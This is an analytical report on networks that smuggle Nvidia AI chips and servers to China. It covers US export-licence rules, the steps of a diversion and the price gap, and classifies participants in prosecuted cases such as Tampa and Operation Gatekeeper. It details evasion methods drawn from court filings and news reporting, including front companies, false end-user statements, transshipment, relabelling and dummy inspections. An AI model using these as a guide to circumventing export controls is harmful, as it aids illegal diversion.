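# AI chip smuggling networks: who takes part and who can expose them

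## What is banned and how a diversion works

AI chip smuggling means sending advanced AI chips, or servers built around them, to buyers in China without the export licence that United States law has required since October 2022. Smugglers usually do this by diversion, which means declaring one buyer or country to the seller and the authorities, then sending the goods to another. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips.

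The chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which Nvidia originally created to handle 3D visuals in video games, according to AFP's *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI*. Drawing a scene means doing the same simple arithmetic on many points at once. Training a neural network requires the same kind of work on a far larger scale, so the chips suit it very well. The data-centre versions, often called AI accelerators, have much more memory and fast links to neighbouring chips, because a large model has to run across hundreds or thousands of them. The chips that matter here are the A100 of 2020, its successor the H100, the H200 (an H100 with larger and faster memory), and the B200 and B300 from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The Rubin generation follows Blackwell.

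Smugglers mostly trade in whole servers. An AI server is a rack-mounted computer that combines several GPUs with ordinary processors, networking, power supplies and cooling. Nvidia's own B300 server holds eight GPUs, according to *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (2026), a report on the black market by the Chinese technology outlet 快科技. Nvidia sells some servers itself, and firms such as Super Micro Computer of California build others around its chips. A single GPU fits in a suitcase, but a server of this class weighs more than 100 kilograms, carries serial numbers and travels as freight, so smuggling one takes more people.

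Chinese companies have domestic alternatives to Nvidia's chips. China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) quotes the analyst Poe Zhao, who thinks Nvidia's chips still make top-level AI work "faster and easier" but are no longer the only path. The quantities at stake are still large. The think tank IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimated that the largest volume of H200s US rules could allow would raise China's total processing power by more than 250 percent over its projected 2026 level, even though the H200 is a generation behind the best chips.

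### The licence requirement and its changes

The ban is formally a permission requirement. A company must apply to the US government before shipping virtually any Nvidia AI chip to China, as Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* explains. Washington says it is worried that advanced AI could give Beijing a military edge. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, decides on the applications. For years it reviewed them under a "presumption of denial", which in practice meant rejecting them.

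In October 2023, a year after the rules began, BIS closed loopholes in them and kept the China-wide licence requirement (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, 2023). From November 2023, exporters also needed a licence to supply the chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips were going to an office elsewhere, such as Singapore. Some firms seem to have forgotten this, because BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that the requirement had never lapsed (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, 2026).

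Chip exports to Southeast Asia stayed open for much longer. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide tiered licensing system, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Bloomberg counted three times that the US planned or considered controls on chip shipments to Thailand but did not impose them. An exporter could therefore send H100s to Bangkok or Kuala Lumpur without a BIS license, provided the buyer was not Chinese-owned and the chips were going to stay there. Most of the schemes in the later sections depend on this gap in the controls.

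The policy loosened in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. The Wire China (2026) notes that the Justice Department revealed an operation against a network smuggling Nvidia chips there on the same day. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for a limited class of chips exported from the United States. These chips must have memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second and a "total processing performance" (TPP) under 21,000, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. BIS calculates TPP by multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H200 is within these limits, but the B200 and B300 are not.

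Under the licence terms in the Federal Register, a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States for use there, and the recipient must screen its own customers. Washington also takes a 25 percent share of the sales. China Money Network reports that these conditions have complicated approvals and that Beijing is reportedly hesitant to buy, so legal sales have not ended smuggling.

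The latest change came on 16 November 2026, when BIS filed a rule that took effect three days later. It added licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion, and restricted the renting of chips to Chinese firms. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council drafted the rule. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) linked its timing to press reports that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect and that they left their dispute over AI chips unresolved.

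### What the law forbids in December 2026

Without a licence from BIS, nobody may do any of the following:

- Send an advanced AI chip, or a server containing one, to mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau. BIS considers H200-class exports from the United States one by one; Blackwell and Rubin chips remain off limits.
- Supply one to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in those places, wherever the company takes delivery.
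- Send one to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, or transfer one within those countries. Qualifying buyers with a US headquarters or US parent are exempt, but the exporter has to report the transaction.
- Supply chips anywhere in the world knowing that they will go into a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power.

These rules also cover resale. A Malaysian firm that resells a controlled server to a Chinese firm breaks US law, even though neither firm is American.

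The last item changes the rules on renting. Until November, Chinese firms could generally rent chips located abroad. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this to a 2009 BIS opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network is not an export. A customer in Shenzhen could log in to GPUs in Malaysia without anyone breaking a rule. Rentals below the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP remain lawful. An H200 scores below 21,000 TPP, so it takes more than 570 of them to reach the threshold. Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting a large rental among several sites that share resources as a unified whole, because BIS counts such "linked" data centres together.

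Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that data centres that already rented to Chinese firms above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. It adds that the control applies to a change of use after export, so a data centre that bought its chips lawfully can break the rule by taking on new customers. A week before the rule, Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026) reported that Nvidia had begun to limit such rentals by holding its partners to a quota of 51 percent non-Chinese business.

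### The steps of a diversion

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) compares five cases in which US prosecutors have described smuggling routes. The cases involve 14 defendants and have so far produced guilty pleas, judgments and one decision excluding key evidence, but much of what prosecutors describe is still allegation. 财经杂志's *倒卖B300* ("Reselling the B300"), an October 2026 report from Shenzhen by the business magazine Caijing, covers the Chinese end of the trade. Each case shows some steps more clearly than others, and the order of the steps varies a little.

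In a diversion, brokers match Chinese buyers with people who have servers or can get them. One broker, whom the magazine calls Zhou Zijie, went to a Shenzhen hotel where an owner of B300 stock was supposedly staying. He found forty or fifty people waiting outside, and everyone he asked was another broker. Greed partly explains the number of brokers, but each extra layer also puts one more person between owners and anyone who might report them. Another broker told the magazine that owners are easy to report and cannot easily tell real customers from competitors and onlookers.

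A front company outside China then places the order, posing as the real buyer or user of the goods. In a Tampa case, prosecutors allege that the buyer was Janford Realtor, which had never completed a property deal. A front can also be a major buyer. The Southeast Asian company in the Super Micro indictment was at one point the server maker's eleventh most profitable customer, according to Bloomberg.

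The supplier will want to know where the servers are going, so the front company signs an end-user statement declaring who will use the goods and where. This statement is the central lie of the scheme. The supplier's sales staff and compliance team decide whether to believe it, and the supplier may be deceived or complicit.

The exporter then declares the contents, value and destination to customs, usually with the help of a freight forwarder (a firm that arranges transport and paperwork for others). In a Los Angeles case, the labels listed Malaysia or Singapore as the destination, and the papers looked valid when the goods left the United States because exports to those countries did not need a licence at the time. The November rule makes this step harder, because a front company in one of the five countries must now deceive BIS as well as the supplier, or pose as American-owned.

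Carriers take the goods to the declared country, and from there a forwarder or local partner sends them on. This routing through a third country is called transshipment. It has many legitimate uses, so a shipping clerk who books the second leg may see nothing odd about it.

Warehouse workers who disguise the servers have at least some reason to suspect a diversion, while a driver can carry a sealed box without knowing anything is wrong. Houston prosecutors allege that workers at a US warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with labels for a nonexistent brand, "SANDKYAN", before export. In the Super Micro case, the equipment was allegedly repacked after export, with some of it going on to China in unmarked boxes.

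People in the trade told 财经杂志 that nearly all the servers enter Shenzhen from Hong Kong and then go on to data centres around the country. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the violation has already happened before the servers reach Shenzhen. An importer on the mainland receives the goods and may leave traces. Zhou looked for likely owners by searching public customs and tax records for trading companies that had suddenly paid large tax bills and declared technology products.

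A large scheme may also need someone to present the servers after delivery if the supplier or BIS asks to inspect them at their declared address. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that participants showed inspectors non-working dummies in place of machines already in China.

The money moves in the opposite direction. The Chinese buyer pays the owner or a senior broker, the front company pays the supplier as any customer would, and banks handle at least the second payment. The buyer usually has to show proof of funds first, and many deals collapse at this step. One would-be customer sent Zhou a screenshot of large bank transactions that turned out to be fake. Zhou was to receive 5,000 USDT, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, for each server, but after two months he had not closed a sale.

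### The price gap

All of these people are paid out of the difference between a server's price in the United States and its price in China. 财经杂志 puts the American factory price of a B300 server at about $550,000 and the asking price in Shenzhen on 10 October 2026 at more than 17 million yuan, or about $2.5 million at the exchange rate the magazine uses. The difference is roughly $2 million per server, and Zhou's fee would have been about 0.25% of that.

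The gap has widened quickly. In April the Shenzhen price was 5.5 to 7 million yuan. By June it had more than doubled in six months, according to the Financial Times, as relayed in TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026). *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that even servers with five-year-old A100s had tripled in price, to as much as $82,000. The most recent figure is $3 million for a B300 server, from a South China Morning Post story summarised on 3 December in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026).

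These prices are dealers' quotes, not records of sales. Resellers told the Post that B300 servers were out of stock, so it is unclear how many sold at $3 million, and many people in the Shenzhen market offer machines they do not have. The gap between the Chinese and American prices is also not all profit, since it has to cover several layers of resellers, freight and the occasional swindle. Yet even the June price, which 快科技 put at about $1.1 million, was double the highest of these estimates of the American price. The same outlet attributes the rise mainly to the crackdown on indirect routes. If that is right, enforcement has been making each successful diversion more profitable for those still willing to try.

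The person or firm in each of these roles could report the others. The owners in Shenzhen plainly worry about this, or they would not keep so many brokers between themselves and their customers. How often does anyone report the others, and how many know enough to try?

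## Who counts as a party to a diversion

To count the people who could expose a diversion, this report defines a *party* as any person or firm whose act or omission was necessary for the diversion, whether or not they knew its purpose. The bank that wires the money and a customs agent who files a false declaration in good faith are both parties. A guard on duty at the warehouse isn't one, because the servers would have reached China without him.

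Parties differ in what they know. A *knowing party* knew that the goods were going to a forbidden destination. A *wilfully blind party* suspected the truth and avoided finding out. A *deceived party* acted on a lie, as a supplier does when it accepts a false end-user statement. An airline that nobody in the scheme ever spoke to is still a deceived party if it relied on shipping papers that named the wrong goods or the wrong destination.

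Only a party that knows about the scheme can defect, meaning report it before being caught. A knowing party has the names and shipping dates, but handing them over means admitting a crime. A deceived supplier can notice something odd and report it, but it knows too little, and a promise of leniency gives it no reason to come forward because it has no crime to confess. A wilfully blind party has a suspicion and few facts, and would have to explain why it hadn't asked sooner. A scheme with twenty parties might therefore include three that could defect and seventeen that would first have to notice something was wrong.

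In the Houston case, the deceived supplier was Lenovo, the Chinese computer maker whose American business sells Nvidia-based servers. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports in October 2025, according to the Justice Department's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Hsu's plea agreement describes an initial deal to buy more than 7,000 H100 and H200 GPUs from Lenovo for around $160 million, The Wire China reports. Lenovo told the outlet that this was a standard domestic sale and that the customer "falsified their identity, paperwork, and compliance assurances". The court documents contain no sign that Lenovo took part in the smuggling.

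In a Florida case about laboratory products, the deceived supplier stopped the scheme. Pen Yu and his partners got millions of dollars in discounts and perks on biochemicals from the supplier, MilliporeSigma, by pretending to be connected to a Florida university. A stockroom employee at the university passed the deliveries to Yu, who prepared them for illegal export to China. Hoodline's *Minneola Man Sentenced to 18 Months for Role in Scheme* (2025) credits MilliporeSigma's compliance officers with stopping the operation. But Yu also had a helper inside the company, Gregory Muñoz, whom he rewarded with gift cards. A single firm can thus contain both a participant in the fraud and the people who expose it, so it is better to classify individuals than companies wherever the evidence allows.

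### What prosecutors must prove about knowledge

Most American chip-smuggling charges rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Violating it is a crime only if the person does so "willfully". In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about unlicensed gun dealing, the Supreme Court took that word to mean that the defendant knew his conduct was unlawful, and appeals courts have read export laws similarly. Prosecutors usually don't have to show that he knew which regulation he was breaking. A broker who knew his servers were going to Shenzhen, but sincerely believed this was legal, is a knowing party under the definition above and still has a defence in court.

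The Tampa charges fit this pattern. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's law firm note *United States Government Steps Up Prosecutions Of Illegal Export Of Supercomputing Technologies* (2025) explains that the indictment accuses the four defendants of intending to evade the export rules and of knowing they needed licences that they never applied for. According to Briefly's *Four Indicted In Alleged Conspiracy To Smuggle Supercomputers and Nvidia Chips*, a digest of a Wired story, a prosecutor named Stern said that one defendant, Cham Li, had shared news articles about the export controls in his text messages and had explained that his father had ways to import the chips. The articles matter more for the charge than the remark about his father, since they bear on whether Li knew the law.

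Attempts at concealment can also be evidence of knowledge. TechRepublic's *Banned Nvidia AI Chips Keep Reaching China Despite US Crackdown* covers another charged case, in which encrypted messages show Stanley Yi Zheng warning Matthew Kelly not to mention China explicitly in their texts because it could draw the government's attention. Such a warning is hard to explain unless the sender knew both where the goods might go and that the government would object.

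Prosecutors depend on this sort of evidence, which affects whom they charge. Someone who never put the destination in writing may have known as much as Li allegedly did but is much harder to convict, so the number of people charged depends partly on how many left messages behind.

Deliberate ignorance is a weak defence. BIS's regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something is true, and investigators may infer that awareness from a person's wilful avoidance of the facts. The Supreme Court drew on criminal law to set a stricter test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. The person must believe the fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A sales clerk who should have wondered about a customer but never did was only careless, so he counts as a deceived party.

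ECRA's list of forbidden acts covers almost every role in a diversion. Nobody may sell, store, transport, finance or forward goods knowing that an export violation has occurred or is about to. Banks and carriers are not exempt. They stay out of an indictment only when they didn't know about the violation or prosecutors can't show that they did.

BIS can also impose civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction, and for most violations it doesn't have to prove knowledge. So an exporter who believed a false end-user statement may well have a violation to disclose, even though it committed no crime. A supplier that sold to another American firm is safer because it exported nothing, which is presumably why Lenovo stressed that its sale was domestic.

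### Borderline parties

A freight forwarder that never opens the box is normally a deceived party, because forwarders routinely move sealed freight and the shipping papers describe the contents as ordinary computer equipment bound for Malaysia. Its status also depends on how much of the route it arranges. If it also books the onward flight to Hong Kong, it knows that the declared destination was false. It is still deceived about the contents if it believes that the box holds goods that anyone can send to Hong Kong. If it has noticed that the description of the goods changes between the two flights, and books the second one without asking why, it is at least close to wilful blindness.

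Forwarders can also be at the centre of a scheme, so the fact that someone is a forwarder is very little evidence of what they knew. The Justice Department's *Virginia company, owner, and senior employee sentenced* announced the sentences of Eleview International, a freight forwarding business, its owner Oleg Nayandin, and Vitaliy Borisenko, who ran its daily forwarding operations. All three had conspired to break ECRA by sending American technology to Russia.

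A nominee director is someone who lends his name to a company that other people run, usually for a fee. He is clearly a party if the scheme needs his signature to register the front company or open its bank account. He also knows that he is hiding who controls the company, but he may not know what it will buy. If he suspects that his client is evading tax and decides not to ask, he has been wilfully blind to that, but the smugglers have still deceived him about the chips. The case against him is much stronger if he signs the end-user statement, since he can hardly believe that a company with no staff or premises will run a room full of AI servers. Singapore prosecutors have charged a nominee director, so these distinctions matter in practice. Even a director who knows nothing about chips can usually tell the police who paid him.

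A salesman who avoids asking questions is the hardest of these to classify, because the classification depends on what he was thinking. BIS has long told exporters to be wary when a product does not fit the buyer's line of business, such as when a small bakery orders sophisticated computers. A salesman who sees such an order, suspects a diversion and tells the customer to keep the delivery address out of his emails is wilfully blind. One who has never read the guidance and thinks only about his commission may be deceived. Because both took the order without asking questions, in practice investigators need a message or a colleague's testimony to tell them apart.

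Muñoz pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, not to an export offence, according to the Justice Department's *Company Insider Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*. His plea establishes that he knew about a fraud on the supplier, but not, by itself, that he knew the products were going to China. People like him may be able to confess only to the fraud, which might not reveal the diversion. They count as knowing parties only if there is other evidence that they knew the destination.

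Someone can move from one class to another while the scheme is running. In a Houston case, the Justice Department's *Criminal Complaint* charges Benlin Yuan with conspiring to violate the export rules. Prosecutors allege that he agreed to direct inspectors not to say that the goods were for China. An inspector who didn't already know the destination would have learned it from that instruction. Concealment often informs people in this way, because they need to know roughly what they are supposed to hide.

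### A lower and an upper count

The lower figure for any case is the number of people prosecutors have charged. It is easy to check, but it leaves out unnamed co-conspirators, even though prosecutors believe they knew about the diversion. It also leaves out buyers in China, whom American courts can rarely reach, and banks and carriers, which usually have no case to answer. The figure can also overcount knowing parties, since a jury may acquit some of the defendants.

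The upper figure is the number of people and firms that the scheme needed. Indictments rarely give enough detail to work this out exactly, so it needs some conventions:

- A firm with a single owner counts together with that owner, as does a shell company with the people who control it. Otherwise one person with three companies would look like four possible informants.
- A plural without a number, such as "co-conspirators", counts as two.
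- The chain of suppliers goes back only as far as the last seller outside the scheme. The firms that made the memory for the chips had no decision to take about the buyer.
- Each payment from abroad needs a bank at either end, and each leg of the route needs a carrier or forwarder.

The upper figure is the higher of two estimates, and the true number could easily be higher still. "Co-conspirators" may mean two people or ten, and a bank counts once even if several of its employees looked at the transfers and any of them might have raised an alarm. The figure can also be too high, because it counts parties that could be replaced. A diversion needs a carrier, but rarely a particular one, and a carrier that asks awkward questions may lose the job to a competitor. The upper figure is best read as the number of places where someone could have noticed the diversion.

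### The Tampa case

On 19 November 2025 a federal court in Florida unsealed an indictment against Hon Ning Ho and Jing Chen of Tampa, Brian Raymond of Huntsville, Alabama, and Cham Li of San Leandro, California. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) alleges that the four conspired between September 2023 and November 2025 to send Nvidia GPUs to China through Malaysia and Thailand without a licence.

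They allegedly planned four exports. The first two delivered 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s, and 50 separate H200s. The government is seeking forfeiture of the H200s.

According to the indictment, Ho, Chen and Li found the customers. Hurtado, Eastland and Herszenhorn, in *US accuses four of smuggling advanced Nvidia chips to China*, report that these buyers ordered through Janford Realtor, the Tampa front company that Ho and Li owned and controlled. Gerut (2025), in *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs*, adds that some orders went through another American company, which the indictment does not name.

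Ho and unnamed co-conspirators bought the chips from several vendors. One was Raymond's company in Alabama, which distributed American technology and was licensed to sell Nvidia GPUs. Gerut says Raymond was its chief executive and sole owner. Axelbank reports in *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* that the goods went from the United States to what prosecutors described as other front groups in Malaysia and Thailand.

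A front company normally exists to deceive the supplier, but if the allegations are true, Raymond, the main supplier prosecutors have named, took part in the scheme. The smugglers would still have needed the false contracts and shipping letters to deceive the American authorities, and perhaps whoever had sold Raymond his stock. Recruiting a supplier removes one of the few parties with both a reason to check the buyer and the staff to do it, but it also adds another person who could defect.

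Prosecutors say that the conspirators received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers, which Courthouse News' *Four arrested in scheme to smuggle AI chips to China* (2025) says came from "entities in China". The Justice Department says that the transfers funded the scheme, so much of the money must have been spent on the chips, although Axelbank's report that the defendants "made" nearly $4 million makes it sound like profit. According to a Verge report carried by Techyes, Janford paid nearly $2 million of the money, about half, to Raymond's company.

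Sorted by role and knowledge, the participants are as follows. Everything in the table about knowledge is allegation or inference.

| Role | Participants | Fewest possible | What they knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners of the front company | Ho and Li | 2 | Knowing, as charged |
| Finder of buyers | Chen | 1 | Knowing, as charged |
| Supplier | Raymond, with his Alabama firm | 1 | Knowing, as charged |
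| Purchasers working with Ho | Unnamed co-conspirators | 2 | Knowing, according to prosecutors |
| Second American company | Unnamed | 1 | Unclear |
| Last seller outside the scheme | Unnamed | 1 | Probably deceived |
| Recipients in transit countries | Firms in Malaysia and Thailand | 2 | Knowing, if they were fronts |
| Buyers in China | Unnamed | 2 | Knew the destination |
| Banks | Sending and receiving banks | 2 | Probably deceived |
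| Carriers or forwarders | One for each leg | 2 | Probably deceived |

The lower figure is therefore four and the upper at least sixteen. The second American company might be two, because Gerut mentions one unnamed firm among those that placed orders and another among the vendors. Li's father isn't in the table. He could have been an importer if Stern's account of the text messages is right, but his son's boast is poor evidence that he handled these chips.

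Ten of the sixteen parties probably knew where the goods were going, so they could have defected. Two of them are buyers in China, who were getting the chips they wanted, and two are firms in Malaysia and Thailand. American investigators could easily have reached the other six, if the unnamed co-conspirators lived in the United States. The six parties who probably didn't know the destination could at most have noticed that something was odd.

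The front company was called Janford Realtor. Gregory Kehoe, the US attorney in Tampa, told Axelbank that a realty firm sending GPUs to Southeast Asia was "a round peg in a square hole". A forwarder or bank employee who saw both the company's name and the nature of the goods had a fair chance of noticing the mismatch. In May 2025 Ho tried to rename the company Janford AI Solutions Realty, possibly because he had noticed it himself.

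Each shipment may have involved far fewer than the sixteen parties to the whole scheme. All four defendants are charged with conspiracy. Ho also faces four counts of violating ECRA, Raymond faces two, and Li and Chen face one each. If each count stands for one export, as Ho's four suggest, the eight counts cover four exports, with an average of two defendants charged per export. The other defendants could have known about a shipment without handling it. Still, the same two or three people may have carried out each diversion, dealing with different outsiders each time.

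All four defendants should still be treated as charged and presumed innocent. EconoTimes still described the Tampa conduct as alleged on 1 December 2026, and did not say whether any pleas or rulings in its survey of five cases concerned these four. After the arrests, a spokeswoman for Kehoe told Hurtado and colleagues that Ho, Chen and Li were in custody and Raymond was out on bond, but Courthouse News reported that all four were in custody. Each ECRA or money-laundering count carries a maximum of 20 years in prison, and each smuggling count carries a maximum of 10.

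The Justice Department credited the investigation to Homeland Security Investigations, the Defense Criminal Investigative Service and BIS, but didn't explain how the case came to light. These agencies must have known about the scheme before the November arrests, because law enforcement had already stopped two of the exports. An informant could have told them, or a vendor who wondered about Janford, or an official reading export filings could have spotted the realtor. Kehoe's remark makes it easy to imagine that an official did, but he was describing how the scheme looked, not how agents found it. Unless someone who knows the investigation explains how it began, the Tampa case can't count as a defection or as proof that nobody defected.

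## Small networks run by resellers and front companies in the United States

A diversion can involve far fewer people than the sixteen parties in the Tampa count. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal described a 26-year-old Chinese student in Singapore who flew home for a holiday with six Nvidia chips in his luggage. An acquaintance from college had asked him to take them, and he earned $100 a chip. He knew the chips were going to China because he carried them there, so he was a knowing party even if he had never heard of BIS. If the acquaintance and the recipient in China also knew, there were three knowing parties. The newspaper's report is based on the student's own account, not on a criminal charge.

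Couriers are a poor way to move large numbers of chips, because every extra batch needs another trip and eventually another person who could talk. The 7,000 or so chips in the Houston case would have taken nearly 1,200 trips at six chips per trip. Even if each courier had flown ten times, more than a hundred people would have known about the smuggling. Paying them would have been easy, since $100 a chip comes to $700,000, less than half a percent of what those chips cost.

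### ALX Solutions

A small network can usually move more chips by freight without adding people, because the same two people can sign the papers for one pallet or fifty. In August 2025, for example, federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, who ran a small California company called ALX Solutions, with sending AI chips to China without a licence. The company allegedly made at least 21 shipments to Singapore and Malaysia. Reuters put the value of the chips at tens of millions of dollars.

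Besides the two defendants, the scheme needed a supplier, firms to receive the goods in Southeast Asia, carriers, banks and a buyer. Only the defendants and the buyer clearly had to know both what was being shipped and where it was going. The Department of Justice alleges that ALX mislabelled a shipment of GPUs in December 2024, and that neither the company nor the defendants applied for a licence.

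The scheme was easier to detect from the payments than from the labels. According to the complaint, companies in Hong Kong and mainland China paid for the chips instead of the supposed importers in Singapore and Malaysia, with one company sending $1 million in January 2024. An ALX bookkeeper or a bank employee who compared the payments with the shipping papers could have seen that the declared customer wasn't the one paying.

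It isn't clear what first led investigators to ALX. The week before the Justice Department announced the case, they searched ALX's office and seized the defendants' phones, which held messages about shipping controlled chips. Such a search normally requires a warrant, so they must have already had some evidence. As of August 2025, both defendants had been charged but not tried.

### Operation Gatekeeper

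The Houston case, which investigators call Operation Gatekeeper, shows what happens when a small network runs into trouble. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, have pleaded guilty. Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan have pleaded not guilty, and all claims below about them and their associates are allegations.

Hsu was a straw buyer, someone who buys in his own name for a hidden customer. The Wire China reports that in October 2024 he bought 60 H100 baseboards from Lenovo for $10.8 million. A baseboard is a circuit board that connects up to eight GPUs. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance team that the user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A logistics company collected the goods in North Carolina, drove them to New York and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

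Hsu may have been the only person in the United States who had to know the whole plan for this shipment of up to 480 GPUs. The logistics company knew the route, but perhaps not that the contents needed a licence. More people abroad knew about the plan. CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* reports that Hsu got his business leads from companies in China and his funding through shell companies. The money reached him through intermediaries in Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia, China and Taiwan, some of whom may have thought the payments were ordinary.

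His next customer was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company. The Wire China found evidence that Shengda, a data-centre logistics firm in Shenzhen, controls it. Fortune Global wired Hsu $1.5 million on 15 January 2025. Two days later he paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 more baseboards. This time he named an AI company in Thailand as the user. BIS agents intercepted the first 32 baseboards in Atlanta in February. According to CyberScoop, their shipping information was wrong and misclassified the goods.

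The seizure led Hsu to expand the scheme and switch to a network of warehouses around New York, where workers covered the Nvidia labels before the goods left the country as "adapters". The Wire China counts five such shipments.

The new route needed several more firms. A Chinese logistics company gave the orders, an American warehouse company received and stacked the pallets, Gong's workers changed the labels, and a New York shipping company filed the export papers. The papers listed an air freight facility near Toronto as the destination and a Colorado company as the exporter. When agents visited the Colorado address, they found a co-working space where nobody had heard of the company.

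#### The warehouse workers

Christopher O'Neill, the BIS agent who swore the Justice Department's complaint against Gong, alleges that Gong organised the relabelling in an encrypted group chat of 20 to 30 people. The chat's name translates as "stick labels in warehouses". He says the workers were called "engineers", and their official task was to test and inspect the goods.

One of them, whom O'Neill calls Engineer-1, did four or five of these jobs. He drove to them in Gong's vehicle, and Gong paid him in cash or by cheque. He told agents that Gong had never explained the purpose of the labels, but that he suspected "it was not a good thing". He had watched videos on Chinese platforms about Nvidia products that the United States barred from China, and he suspected these were the same products. He said he didn't know where the boxes went after he left.

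An undercover agent at the warehouse asked Engineer-1 why he was changing the labels. Engineer-1 replied that it was for "export purposes" and that they shouldn't discuss the problems. If he never asked Gong where the goods were going, he was wilfully blind. He could have given investigators Gong's name, the warehouse addresses and the dates, but he had reason to avoid them because he had entered the country illegally. He talked only after agents arrested him for the illegal entry on 29 May.

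Disguising a large amount of equipment took very little labour. On the evening of 29 April, a member of the chat reported that the crew had finished all 60 units in that day's job. O'Neill takes "units" to mean baseboards. At roughly $185,000 each, the price Hsu had agreed with Lenovo, 60 baseboards would be worth about $11 million. When the undercover agent visited two weeks later, he found only two workers.

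#### Who must have seen the relabelling

Gong, the workers and anyone who followed the group chat could see the relabeling. Members posted photographs of the boards before and after the change. A user called "4.32" asked for measurements so that two new labels would cover the barcode and the Nvidia trademark. Some members had Chinese phone numbers, and one of them, who had trained Engineer-1, had since returned to China. The chat's 20 to 30 members were all possible witnesses, but fewer may have taken part in the scheme, because it may not have needed people who only read the messages.

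It is harder to tell how much the American warehouse company knew. Its orders gave the number, weight and dimensions of the pallets but left out the usual description of the contents. Its representative watched at least one inspection, saw Nvidia's name on the goods and took photographs. After the workers had repackaged everything, the company had the boxes put back on pallets. Anyone who saw the boxes before and after the inspection could have noticed that the maker's name had changed. The representative might still have believed that this was a strange but lawful way to prepare stock for resale.

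The New York shipping company received the goods after they were relabelled, so its staff may not have known about the relabelling. They told agents that the shipments were adapters and that someone in Hong Kong directed the shipments. They had other reasons to be suspicious, because a customer in Hong Kong was arranging for a Colorado company to send adapters to Canada, and one set of papers in March listed 23 "Sandkyan" adapter groups with Fortune Global as the final recipient. On this evidence, the staff were probably deceived about the contents but not about every destination. Lenovo could not have seen the new labels because Hsu's side collected the goods before they were relabelled.

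#### The hired inspectors

BIS removed the goods from the warehouse on 13 May 2025, and the smugglers thought the undercover agent had stolen them. One smuggler offered the agent $1 million to return them but wanted an inspection before paying. Tyler Fox, who swore the Justice Department's complaint against Yuan, alleges that Yuan helped arrange for six inspectors. At least four worked for Yuan's company in Virginia, which The Wire China identifies as Asiacom Americas, a subsidiary of a Beijing data-centre company.

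The inspectors certainly saw that the goods were relabelled. On 27 May they opened each box while agents watched, and checked the contents against instructions with photographs of Nvidia labels and the altered boards. Yuan had received a document with similar photographs six days earlier. It is less clear whether the inspectors knew the goods were going to China. Yuan had agreed to tell them not to mention the destination, but Fox doesn't record whether he did. Inspectors sent by their boss to count circuit boards in New Jersey may not think of themselves as smugglers.

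According to Fox, Yuan joined the conspiracy around 21 May, when BIS was already holding the goods. The network had not needed him or his inspectors for the shipments that had reached China by then. It needed them only when it tried to recover the goods it had lost, and this brought in several people who could later testify against it.

#### The staff in Hong Kong and Shenzhen

The people at Fortune Global and Shengda most clearly knew about the smuggling. Fox treats three people linked to these firms as co-conspirators. One was the contact person on the export papers for Canada, another negotiated the $1 million payment, and a third gave instructions to remove Nvidia labels from a separate batch of chips. Several unidentified members of Yuan's group chat also seem to have spoken for Fortune Global. Gong and Engineer-1 belonged to another chat, whose title named Fortune Global and described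 it as a label-changing service for equipment in New York.

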